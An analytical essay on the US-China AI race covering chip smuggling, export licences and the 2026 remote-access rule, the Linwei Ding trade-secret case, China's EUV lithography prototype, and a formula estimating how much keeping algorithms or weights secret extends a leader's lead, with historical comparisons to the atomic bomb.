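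Nobody knows how many chips are smuggled into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth had reached China in three months. At the normal price of about $30,000 each, that would be about 33,000 chips, or 130,000 a year, but smugglers charge more, so $1 billion would buy fewer. If either estimate is roughly right, Hao Global accounted for a percent or two of the trade.

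### Legal sales in late 2026

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which is now two generations behind Nvidia's best chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions added in January. Shipments to China could not exceed half of what American customers bought, an independent party had to test the chips in the United States, and the government would collect a 25% tariff as the chips passed through the country. Buyers also needed procedures for complying with export rules.

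The government's checks on buyers seem to have been weak. One company that passed them, New Matrix, listed its address as an empty building northwest of Beijing, where New York Times reporters found no staff or office equipment, according to Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips*. The company's owners have ties to an investment firm that the United States restricts.

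For most of 2026, though, China's government kept most of the chips out. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent got their first deliveries in August. Each company's allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Reuters reports summarized in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* put about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong by November, waiting because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. According to the same reports, several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

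On 17 November Nvidia said that it had sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the previous quarter and was no longer shipping any. It gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The sales figure is hard to reconcile with the 600,000 chips reported in Hong Kong, which would cost $18 billion at $30,000 each. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sold, or the reported number is too high.

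Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. It seems willing to leave its AI developers short of chips now to build a chip industry that Washington can't cut off.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can also rent chips that stay in another country. An engineer in Beijing can, for example, send data and code to a data centre in Malaysia and get back a trained model. Until recently this was mostly legal. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, had advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its rules because the customer receives no hardware, software or technology. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, quotes that advice.

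In November 2026, BIS issued a rule to close the gap (BIS, 2026). A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a Chinese-owned company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The same applies to several data centres that share their work. Chips already installed abroad can fall under the rule if their owner starts using them to provide this access (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

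The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. The same run would take about five months on 750 H100s. V3 came out in December 2024, and training a leading model now takes far more computing power. But a company could apparently rent just under the limit at each of several unconnected sites, which would be awkward for one big training run but fine for experiments or for running finished models.

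Enforcement depends on data centres finding out who their customers are. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule also covers a customer who trains or supplies models for a Chinese company, and that a supplier can't claim ignorance if the data centre refuses to answer questions. A well-made shell company could still pass as an ordinary customer. Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States and reports on them. The rule may also face a legal challenge, because BIS earlier backed a bill to give it this power, apparently thinking that existing law did not.

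The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by between $44 billion and $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). At the last quarter's rate, Nvidia's licensed sales to China would have been about $10 billion a year. The difference suggests that Chinese companies were counting on rented chips abroad far more than on legal imports. The forecast is only a rough guide, since it may include lost sales to other customers in the five countries.

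AI labs can't do much about any of this, although the rule helps protect them. Someone who stole a model's weights could run the model on rented chips, so a limit on renting also limits how many copies they could run.

### The Linwei Ding case

Chip designs are the one kind of hardware secret that some AI labs hold themselves. Google designs its own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and in 2022 one of its engineers began stealing files about them.

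Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google in 2019 and worked on its AI supercomputers. According to the 2024 indictment, he got the files out by pasting their contents into the Notes app on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading those to a personal account, which kept Google from noticing straight away. He did this for about a year. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the material to his own computer, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

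The department says that he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports about 14,000 pages, 105 of them containing trade secrets. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* refers to over 100 documents, so the 105 may be documents rather than pages. The documents described how TPUs and Google's systems of graphics chips work, the software that makes thousands of chips act as one supercomputer, and a network card that Google designed to connect the chips.

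Around June 2022, shortly after he began copying, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, Rongshu. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan. He told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's AI supercomputers. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document about Google's platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". While promoting the company in China, Ding had an intern use his Google badge so that he would appear to be at the office.

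In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing them to benefit a foreign government. Toner told the Senate in April that this was the first AI-related conviction under the Economic Espionage Act. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts but let the trade-secret convictions stand. He found too little evidence that Ding had known or intended that his thefts would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

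On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months. Ding must also pay more than $189,000, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. At sentencing the judge called the theft "systematic" and "brazen". In his August ruling he had called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, according to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026).

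Better security at Google could well have stopped him. His lawyers argued that much of the material was open to many employees and contractors. If that is true, dividing it into compartments would have limited what he could reach. ISL3 monitoring would also have had a year to catch him. He was careless and still went on for a year, so a trained spy could probably have taken much more.

### What a stolen chip design is worth

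His lawyers also said nobody had shown any commercial use of the files. The chip designs would have been hard to use without a leading-edge factory.

Engineers first design a chip's architecture, which sets what its parts do and how they work together. They then draw a layout of billions of transistors that follows the rules of one factory's manufacturing process. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, would have to redraw a layout meant for TSMC to suit its own less advanced process, and the resulting chips would be slower or use more power. The architecture would still be useful, but Huawei and other Chinese companies already design capable AI chips. They mainly lack factories that can make enough chips.

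A company could also trick TSMC into making its chips. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million dies (the pieces of silicon at the heart of a chip) for Huawei's Ascend AI chips. Shell companies had placed the orders, and TSMC did not know the real customer. Huawei was using its own design, but a thief could try the same method to get a stolen design made. The November 2026 rule also requires foundries to check more carefully who the real customer is.

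Ding's files on software may have been worth more to China than those on chips. The software that coordinates thousands of chips doesn't need a leading-edge factory, and parts of it could be adapted to other hardware. It would be especially useful to Huawei, which makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them.

### How manufacturing secrets get out

Most chip manufacturing secrets are recipes. To make an advanced chip, a factory puts each disc of silicon through hundreds of steps of coating, exposing, etching and cleaning. Each step has its own settings for temperature, pressure, timing and chemistry, which chipmakers develop over years of trial and error.

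South Korean companies have lost some of these recipes to China. In December 2025 prosecutors in Seoul charged ten people over the leak of Samsung's process for an advanced generation of memory chips to CXMT, China's main maker of such memory. They said one former Samsung researcher had written out hundreds of process steps by hand, so there were no downloads for Samsung to notice. They also said the leak had helped CXMT become the first Chinese company to mass-produce this kind of chip, in 2023. In 2024 a Korean court convicted a Chinese citizen who had worked at SK Hynix and printed thousands of pages on solving production problems before she joined Huawei.

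These leaks matter for AI because AI chips need stacks of very fast memory, and SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron make nearly all of it. Chinese companies are still learning to make it, and a shortage could limit China's production of AI chips even if SMIC made enough processors.

In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people with stealing secrets of TSMC's newest process, allegedly to help the Japanese equipment maker Tokyo Electron win orders from TSMC. China has gained more from TSMC through hiring. Liang Mong-song, a senior TSMC researcher, left for Samsung and then became joint head of China's SMIC in 2017. Within about five years SMIC was making chips that analysts compared with the generation TSMC had introduced in 2018. It's hard to say how much of this was due to Liang, because many other people worked on the chips and SMIC could still buy most of its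 machines abroad.

### The Chinese lithography machine

The hardest chipmaking machine to copy uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest circuits. Only ASML sells it. Each machine weighs 180 tons and costs around $250 million, and ASML says it has never sold one to a customer in China. But *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (Reuters, December 2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype early in 2025. The prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. Reuters relied on unnamed people who knew the project, and the Chinese government did not comment.

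Former ASML engineers built the prototype, and the sources said it would have been nearly impossible without them. Many were recently retired and born in China. In a recruitment drive that began in 2019, China offered chip experts signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). The recruits used false names at work. The project also took parts from old ASML machines and bought other parts second-hand, sometimes through middlemen who hid the real buyer. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and reassemble them while a camera films each desk, and those who succeed get a bonus.

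Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) quotes a prominent China watcher suggesting this was a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities. It's not clear what they could have done. ASML already limits knowledge of its EUV machines to selected employees, but it can't decide where people work after they leave, and European privacy law limits how closely it can track them. In 2019 the company won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets, but he filed for bankruptcy and still operates in Beijing.

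The Chinese project has stricter rules than most AI labs. Huawei, which coordinates much of the work, keeps its chip teams isolated from one another. Many team members sleep on site and may not go home during the working week, and those on sensitive tasks have limited phone access. Several people still described the project to Reuters.

### From a prototype to a working factory

ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, and the first commercially available chips made with the technology came out in 2019. China may need less time because it knows that the technology works and can hire people who have built it. The government wants China's prototype to make working chips by 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. After making a few chips, China would still have a lot of work to do before it could produce them by the million.

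To make chips in volume, the machine has to run around the clock. It makes light by firing a laser at drops of molten tin 50,000 times a second, and it must do so for months without spraying tin onto the mirrors. If the light is too weak, each disc takes longer to expose and the factory makes fewer chips. According to Chinese media cited by Asia Times, two teams are working on light sources in parallel.

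The mirrors seem to be the worst problem. ASML gets them from the German company Zeiss, which takes months to make each one. Hiring ASML's engineers doesn't give China the skills of Zeiss or of the companies that supply the lasers and many other parts. No single employee or company knows how to build the whole machine. A Chinese institute has made optics good enough to run the prototype, but they need much more refinement.

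The factory then has to reach a good yield, the share of its chips that work. If a chip takes 1,000 steps and each step goes right 99.9% of the time, only 37% of the chips will work. At 99.99%, 90% will. Engineers raise the yield by tracing faults to their causes, and much of that skill is tacit. A stolen recipe gives them a good start, but they still have to adjust it to their own equipment. Soviet engineers had similar trouble with American chips.

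A poor yield hurts AI chips more than phone chips because AI chips are bigger and so more likely to contain a flaw. If there is one random flaw per ten square centimetres, about 90% of one-square-centimetre phone chips will be perfect, but only 45% of eight-square-centimetre AI chips. With five times as many flaws, those figures fall to 61% and 2%. Manufacturers can save some imperfect chips by switching off the faulty parts, so the real losses are smaller. Still, a company that sells millions of phone chips may struggle to make AI chips.

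SMIC makes AI chips for Huawei without EUV. It uses an older kind of lithography machine and prints the finest patterns in several passes, which takes longer and gives more chances for error.

### How much computing power each side has

Estimates of Chinese output differ widely. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026, about twice as many as in 2025, which would mean around 300,000 in 2025. Some of the difference may come from Huawei's stockpile of the dies that TSMC unknowingly made, which Huawei could turn into finished chips without SMIC's help. Kessler also had a policy to defend, and Huawei's output may not match its plan.

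A 910C is about 80% as fast as an H200 and has less memory. Huawei's 600,000 chips would therefore have less computing power than the H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. If both figures are right, by admitting those H200s China could more than double the computing power it would add in a year from Huawei's main AI chip alone.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former American official who favours export controls, compared total computing power instead of the number of chips. In December 2025 he estimated that Huawei's output would equal 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster and it sells far more of them. His comparison leaves out Huawei's Chinese competitors, but also the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

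The gap in installed chips is probably smaller than the gap in new production, because Chinese companies legally bought many Nvidia chips earlier. In Epoch AI's 2025 dataset of large AI computing clusters, the United States had about 75% of the computing power and China about 15%. The dataset covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world total, and Chinese companies have become more secretive about what they own. It also counted chips by location, so a cluster in Malaysia that a Chinese company rented did not count as Chinese.

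American developers can probably use five to ten times as much computing power as Chinese ones. The ratio could be lower if smugglers bring in hundreds of thousands of chips a year, or higher if the new rule cuts off most renting abroad and Beijing keeps refusing imports.

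## How much of a lead remains when some inputs leak and others do not?

An idea that halves the compute needed for a given result helps a developer as much as doubling its chips. Forecasters therefore multiply a developer's physical compute by its algorithmic efficiency and call the product effective compute. Comparing two developers' effective compute gives a rough estimate of how many months one trails the other, and shows how much of that lag depends on secrets.

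### The lag formula

Suppose that a model's capability depends only on the effective compute behind it, and that the rival's compute grows as fast as the leader's. Then:

lag in years = ln(compute ratio × algorithm ratio) / ln(yearly growth of the leader's effective compute)

The compute ratio is how many times more computing power the leader has, and the algorithm ratio is how many times more the leader gets out of the same computing power. If the leader's effective compute grows 15-fold a year and is now 15 times the rival's, the rival is where the leader was a year ago. The logarithms (ln) extend this calculation to other numbers.

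Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the compute used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year. Combined with the threefold yearly gain from algorithms, effective compute grows about 15-fold a year. If every idea leaks at once, a leader with ten times the rival's compute is ahead by ln 10 / ln 15 = 0.85 years, or about 10 months. If ideas leak after six months, the leader's algorithms are √3, or about 1.7, times as efficient as the rival's, and the lead is about 13 months. If they leak after twelve months, the leader's algorithms are three times as efficient and the lead is about 15 months.

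The tenfold ratio is only an assumption. American developers probably have five to ten times as much compute as Chinese ones, so the table also gives the lag in months for smaller advantages:

| Leader's compute advantage | Ideas leak at once | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 10.2 | 12.6 | 15.1 |
| 7x | 8.6 | 11.1 | 13.5 |
| 5x | 7.1 | 9.6 | 12.0 |

In every row, keeping ideas secret for six months adds only 2.4 months to the lag. Algorithms account for about 40% of the growth in the leader's effective compute (ln 3 / ln 15), so each month of secrecy adds about 0.4 months. A rival with as many chips as the leader but ideas six months old would be about 2.4 months behind.

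Other published growth rates change the results somewhat. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also gives 5x a year for compute, but 2x to 6x for algorithms. With a tenfold compute advantage and ideas leaking six months late, the lag is then 11 to 14 months. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies better hardware (1.5x), more investment (2.5x) and better algorithms (3x), and rounds the result down to 10x a year, which gives a lag of 15 months under the same assumptions. Faster growth shortens the lag because the leader needs less time to multiply its effective compute by any given factor.

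Most of these estimates exceed the half-year lag that tests suggest. If effective compute grows 15x a year, a six-month lag would mean that the leader had only 3.9 times as much as the rival, which is less than its probable advantage in chips alone. The discrepancy may arise partly because no single American lab has all the American chips, and the labs use many of theirs to serve customers. Chinese developers may also gain more from distillation and their own research than the formula allows for, or the true lag may be longer than the visible one. The formula is more useful for comparing leaks than for predicting the lag.

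### Matching a fixed capability

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. Under the access effect, more developers can afford a given capability over time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Under the performance effect, the same budget buys a better model each year. The biggest spenders benefit from this too, so they can stay ahead while their older capabilities spread. They lose that advantage on tasks with a ceiling, where a better model eventually makes little difference.

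A rival whose compute stays at a tenth of what the leader used has to wait for algorithms to become ten times as efficient. At 3x a year, that takes ln 10 / ln 3 years, or about 25 months. If the rival's compute also grows fivefold a year, the wait falls to 10 months, the same as the lag when ideas leak immediately.

Algorithms may improve much faster than 3x a year for developers who are catching up. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimates in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (December 2025) that the compute needed to match an existing capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. At 16x a year, the rival with a fixed tenth of the compute needs 10 months to catch up, and at 60x it needs 7.

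If compute also grows fivefold a year, the rival would match each new model after about six months at a catch-up rate of 16x and five months at 60x. This fits the observed lag better than the first calculation did. But the catch-up rate includes what followers learn from the leader through distillation, published papers, stolen ideas and knowing that something can be done, so security could lower it. If security could cut the rate from 16x to 3x, the wait would rise from about six months to ten. In practice, security would gain less than those four months, because much of the catching up relies on published work and the rival's own discoveries.

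### Why the estimates differ

*The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3x to 60x a year for algorithmic progress. The low figure comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models by Anson Ho and colleagues. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Ho and colleagues considered only pretraining and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

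Scher looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and included improvements from later stages of training. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis index, he found the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them and fitted a line through them. The lines showed the compute needed to reach a given score falling by 2x to 30,000x a year, with a weighted average of 57x and a median of 16x. Some lines rest on only two or three models, so one wrong estimate of training compute can change the slope greatly. After considering other evidence, he estimated 20x a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2x and 200x.

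One critic thought two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had distorted the result. Both used a lot of compute for their capabilities, so almost any later model looks efficient by comparison. When Scher removed them, the average fell to 44x and the median stayed at 16x. The critic withdrew the objection but still thought the wide spread of slopes made the method unreliable. Their forecasts for the following year were close, at about 13x and 20x.

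Some of the difference is real, because followers have an easier task. They can distil a stronger model, which nobody at the frontier can do. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the early distilled model DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and needed only 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Estimates of algorithmic progress usually leave out the teacher's compute, so the student seems to reflect an enormous advance in algorithms. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, also allows that better algorithms may reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities faster than they extend the frontier.

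Reasoning models complicate the comparison further. In Scher's data, two Alibaba models came out seven and a half months apart, and the newer one did better with about a tenth of the training compute, a reduction of about 40x a year. But the newer model costs more to run because it writes much more before answering, so counting only training compute understates its cost.

Ho now guesses 10x a year for all of training, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x, though he admits that his answer could change from day to day. He suspects that most of the gain comes from better data rather than better algorithms. If so, a rival could get part of it from the firms that sell data to the labs. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a lower guess, about 4x a year, from Anthropic's Dario Amodei in 2025. Amodei can see Anthropic's unpublished results, but he gave no calculation. A rate between 3x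 and 10x seems reasonable for estimating how far a rival lags behind a leader that keeps improving. The higher figures suit estimates of when a rival will match a capability that already exists.

### What company-specific methods are worth

The regression by Mertens and colleagues gives some idea of the algorithm ratio between real companies. It expresses a model's test score as log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of a right answer), so that the four influences add up:

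log-odds of score = effect of compute + effect of release period + effect of company + whatever is left over

Ten times as much compute raises the log-odds by 0.79. The company effects imply that OpenAI got 4.6 times as much from each unit of compute as DeepSeek did, which would add about 7 months to its lead under the lag formula. With a sevenfold advantage in compute as well, OpenAI would be more than 15 months ahead, much further than tests suggest. But both companies' effects are so uncertain that the true ratio could easily be 1.

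Comparing the best models in the data shows why compute gets 80–90% of the credit at the frontier. Meta's Llama 2 70B led at the start with a score of 30% (adjusted for guessing), and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 led at the end with 85%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. Extra compute contributed +2.9, which is more than the whole rise. Shared progress added +0.7 and the difference between the two companies +0.3. The remainder, about −1.3, is specific to the two models, as GPT-4.5 did worse than its compute and OpenAI's record would predict.

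Models from the same company also differed widely in how efficiently they used compute. After allowing for compute and release date, one near the top of the range was 41 times as efficient as one near the bottom. Some of those models were specialists that did badly on a general test, but much of the difference between models still doesn't seem to come from a stable company secret that a thief could steal once and use repeatedly.

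The 7.5-fold progress shared by all developers is roughly 3.5x a year, close to the usual estimate of 3x. But in the regression, all of it falls before mid-2024. The leading labs may have stopped sharing their best methods by then. Later progress may also have gone into reasoning models, which the main analysis leaves out, or the estimates may be too noisy to show the timing.

A mathematics test gave similar results, with compute explaining about three-quarters of the best models' performance. Dropping 16 models whose compute was an outside estimate didn't change the main conclusion. But the data end in March 2025, and developers have since put much more effort into reinforcement learning. A regression on older models can't measure how much secret reinforcement learning methods are worth.

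### Gains that grow with scale

The lag formula assumes that an idea multiplies everyone's compute by the same factor. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models and removing modern improvements from them. Most of the improvements were worth less than 2x each, and all of them together were worth less than 10x. They also compared the transformer with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

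Extending the trend to the largest training runs of 2023 gives a gain of about 350x from the transformer. Training smaller models on more text, which DeepMind reported in 2022, adds another 3.7x. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the progress they could account for between 2012 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to these two changes, both of which Google and DeepMind published.

If they are right, much of what looks like a steady stream of new ideas is a few old ones applied with more and more compute. In the extreme case where nobody finds anything new, the leader's effective compute grows only as fast as its chips, at 5x a year. A rival with a tenth of the compute would then be ln 10 / ln 5, or 1.4 years (17 months), behind, even though the leader has no secrets to protect.

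A lab that found an advance as important as the transformer would have a very valuable secret. An advance worth 350x would add ln 350 / ln 15 years, or about 26 months, to the lag for as long as it stayed secret. A rival with few chips might also struggle to find it independently, because such an advance can look unremarkable in small experiments. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by a University of Chicago team, which found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and confirm. Learning that a method works at full scale could therefore spare a rival an experiment it lacks the compute to run. The average of 3x a year is a poor guide to the value of a secret like that.

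The evidence for this is rather thin. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters and projected the results to training runs at least ten thousand times larger. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites the same study for a total gain of 6,930x, apparently from an earlier version. The current version gives 3,360x, so the result depends heavily on the details of the projection. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on better data or the later stages of training, which are probably where many of the labs' current secrets are.

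### Secrets against a larger cluster

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work at OpenAI, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that coming algorithmic breakthroughs "will matter more than a 10x or 100x larger cluster". If algorithms improve 3x a year, a lab has to withhold 2.1 years of progress for its secrets to match the advantage of a 10x larger cluster, and 4.2 years to match a 100x larger one. His own figure for the underlying trend, half an order of magnitude a year, gives 2 and 4 years. He expected further gains from letting models use tools and reason at length. At Ho's rate of 10x a year, which includes such gains, one and two years would be enough.

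These times assume that the rival neither learns nor discovers anything. If the rival's own research improves its algorithms by √3, or about 1.7x, a year while the leader's improve by 3x, the leader's secret advantage grows only 1.7x a year. That advantage then takes 4.2 years to match a cluster ten times as large and 8.4 years to match one a hundred times as large. No AI lab is known to have kept an important method from its competitors for nearly that long.

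In 2024, Aschenbrenner expected American labs to be years ahead if they could keep their secrets. More than two years later, the visible lag is still about half a year. He could reply that the labs never secured their secrets, and he did predict that they would leak key breakthroughs within two years. A sceptic could say that Chinese researchers found most of the methods themselves or read about them. Both explanations fit a short lag, so the lag alone can't show which is right.

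He is more convincing when he argues that security is worth the slowdown it may cause. He thinks that even if it slowed algorithmic progress by 10%, the country would do better to keep the remaining 90% as an advantage than to let a rival steal everything. By the lag formula, six months of secrecy adds a one-time 2.4 months to the lead. If the rival does its own research at the old pace, a 10% slowdown in algorithms alone shrinks the lead by about half a month a year, so the lead would stay larger than without secrecy for about five years. If the rival only copies, the slowdown doesn't shrink the lead, because the copies arrive more slowly too.

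### If AI does the research

Old ideas become a greater handicap if AI systems speed up the search for new ones. Suppose that they raise algorithmic progress from 3x to 30x a year. A tenfold cluster is then worth only 8 months of withheld progress, and a hundredfold one 16 months. The table shows the lag in months for a rival with a tenth of the compute:

| Yearly algorithmic progress | Ideas leak at once | Ideas leak after 6 months | Share of the lag due to late ideas |
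|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 10.2 | 12.6 | 19% |
| 10x | 7.1 | 10.6 | 33% |
| 30x | 5.5 | 9.6 | 42% |

Further down the table, the lag gets shorter but the rival's disadvantage in effective compute grows. If the rival gets ideas six months late, the leader has 17 times its effective compute when algorithmic progress is 3x a year, and 55 times when it is 30x. A lab in this position has a much stronger reason than a lab has today to accept the disruption that compartments and sealed buildings cause.

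Research hasn't reached that speed yet. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate what it would take for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. Each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has made it 9% more productive since coding agents launched, though both figures are very uncertain. They think the effect has been getting stronger and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

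Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that if software alone can drive such a feedback loop, AI could become extremely powerful very quickly without better hardware. Ho thinks a shortage of compute would probably hold it back, though he sees about a 15% chance of software progressing by five orders of magnitude in a year. The experiments need chips too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments and other development work. A stolen result could save a rival many experiments, which the lag formula doesn't account for, so secrets may be worth more to the rival than the table suggests when chips are scarce.

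Automated research would also make independent discovery harder for a rival with fewer chips. Today a developer can partly make up for a shortage of chips by hiring good researchers. If AI systems did the research, a leader with ten times the chips could run ten times as many researchers of the same quality, as well as more experiments.

### One theft of the weights

If a rival steals the leader's newest model, the rival's lag falls to zero on the day it can run that model. The lag then grows by a month every month until the rival's own models overtake the stolen one.

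Take again a rival with a tenth of the compute and ideas six months late, which would normally be 12.6 months behind. The rival might do better than simply running the stolen model, by training it further. The last column assumes, generously, that the effective compute of the rival's own latest training run adds to what the leader put into the stolen model:

| Months since the theft | Lag if the rival uses the better of the stolen model and its own | Lag if it trains the stolen model further |
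|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 5.1 |
| 12 | 12 | 9.2 |
| 18 | 12.6 | 11.5 |
| 24 | 12.6 | 12.3 |

After two years, almost none of the gain is left. For a rival that is normally only six months behind, as Chinese developers seem to be, the benefit of running the stolen model would last six months.

A spy who can repeat the theft is much more useful to the rival than one who can steal only once. If the rival got a copy of the lab's latest model every six months, its lag would never exceed six months and would average three, however few chips it had for training. A lab that discovers a theft therefore gains a good deal by closing the route, even though it can't get the stolen file back.

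Aschenbrenner worries most about the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself. "Any lead the US had would vanish," he writes. That would be true on the day of the theft, but the rival would then be running the same model on a tenth of the chips. Even if the rival's copies matched every idea the leader had, with algorithms improving 30x a year, the leader's extra compute would bring the lag back to five and a half months. If having fewer copies limited the rival's algorithmic progress to √30, or 5.5x, a year, the lag would be almost ten months after a year and still growing.

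Without the stolen model, the rival might have stayed at 3x a year, and the leader's advantage in algorithms would have grown tenfold that year. So the theft would keep helping the rival long after the stolen model was out of date. Aschenbrenner also thinks that at this stage a lead of even a few months could be militarily decisive. If he is right, the leader might keep a lead that matters after such a theft, but only if it still had far more chips.

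## Has secrecy preserved earlier technological leads?

The United States has tried to keep several technologies from its rivals. Three cases are useful comparisons for AI, because in each the rival spied on a large scale and historians or defence analysts have some idea of what it gained.

| Technology | What the United States protected | What the rival got | How far behind the rival was | What slowed the rival |
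|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Bomb design and production methods | A detailed description of the plutonium bomb | 4 years | Uranium, and the plants to process it |
| Microchips | Designs, machines and materials | Sample chips, documents, some machines | About 5 years, chip after chip | Impure materials, imprecise machines, little practice |
| Stealth fighters | Designs, engines and software | About 50 terabytes of data and a crashed aircraft | 12 years for a fighter, about 20 for its intended engine | Engines, sensors and software |

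### The atomic bomb

The Soviet Union heard about the Western atomic bomb projects almost as soon as they began. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*, when Britain secretly decided in 1941 to start research, an informant in its civil service told the Soviets within days. The Soviet spy ring in the United States learned of the Manhattan Project before the FBI did.

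Scientists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, lived on site and had to report contacts outside their usual circles, according to AI Frontiers. At least four people there still spied for the Soviet Union. The most important was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British team. He passed on information ranging from Britain's early uranium research to the theory of the hydrogen bomb, according to the New Statesman (2019). In June 1945, a month before the first American test, he gave a courier a description of the plutonium bomb.

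The plutonium bomb used explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction took off. Los Alamos had first planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another, as in a gun, but found in 1944 that the chain reaction would start too early and blow the pieces apart. Anyone who knew this could skip the gun design for plutonium.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, 49 months after the first American test. The bomb was a close copy of the American one. Soviet physicists had a lighter and more powerful design of their own, which they tested in 1951, but their leaders wanted to start with a design that had already worked.

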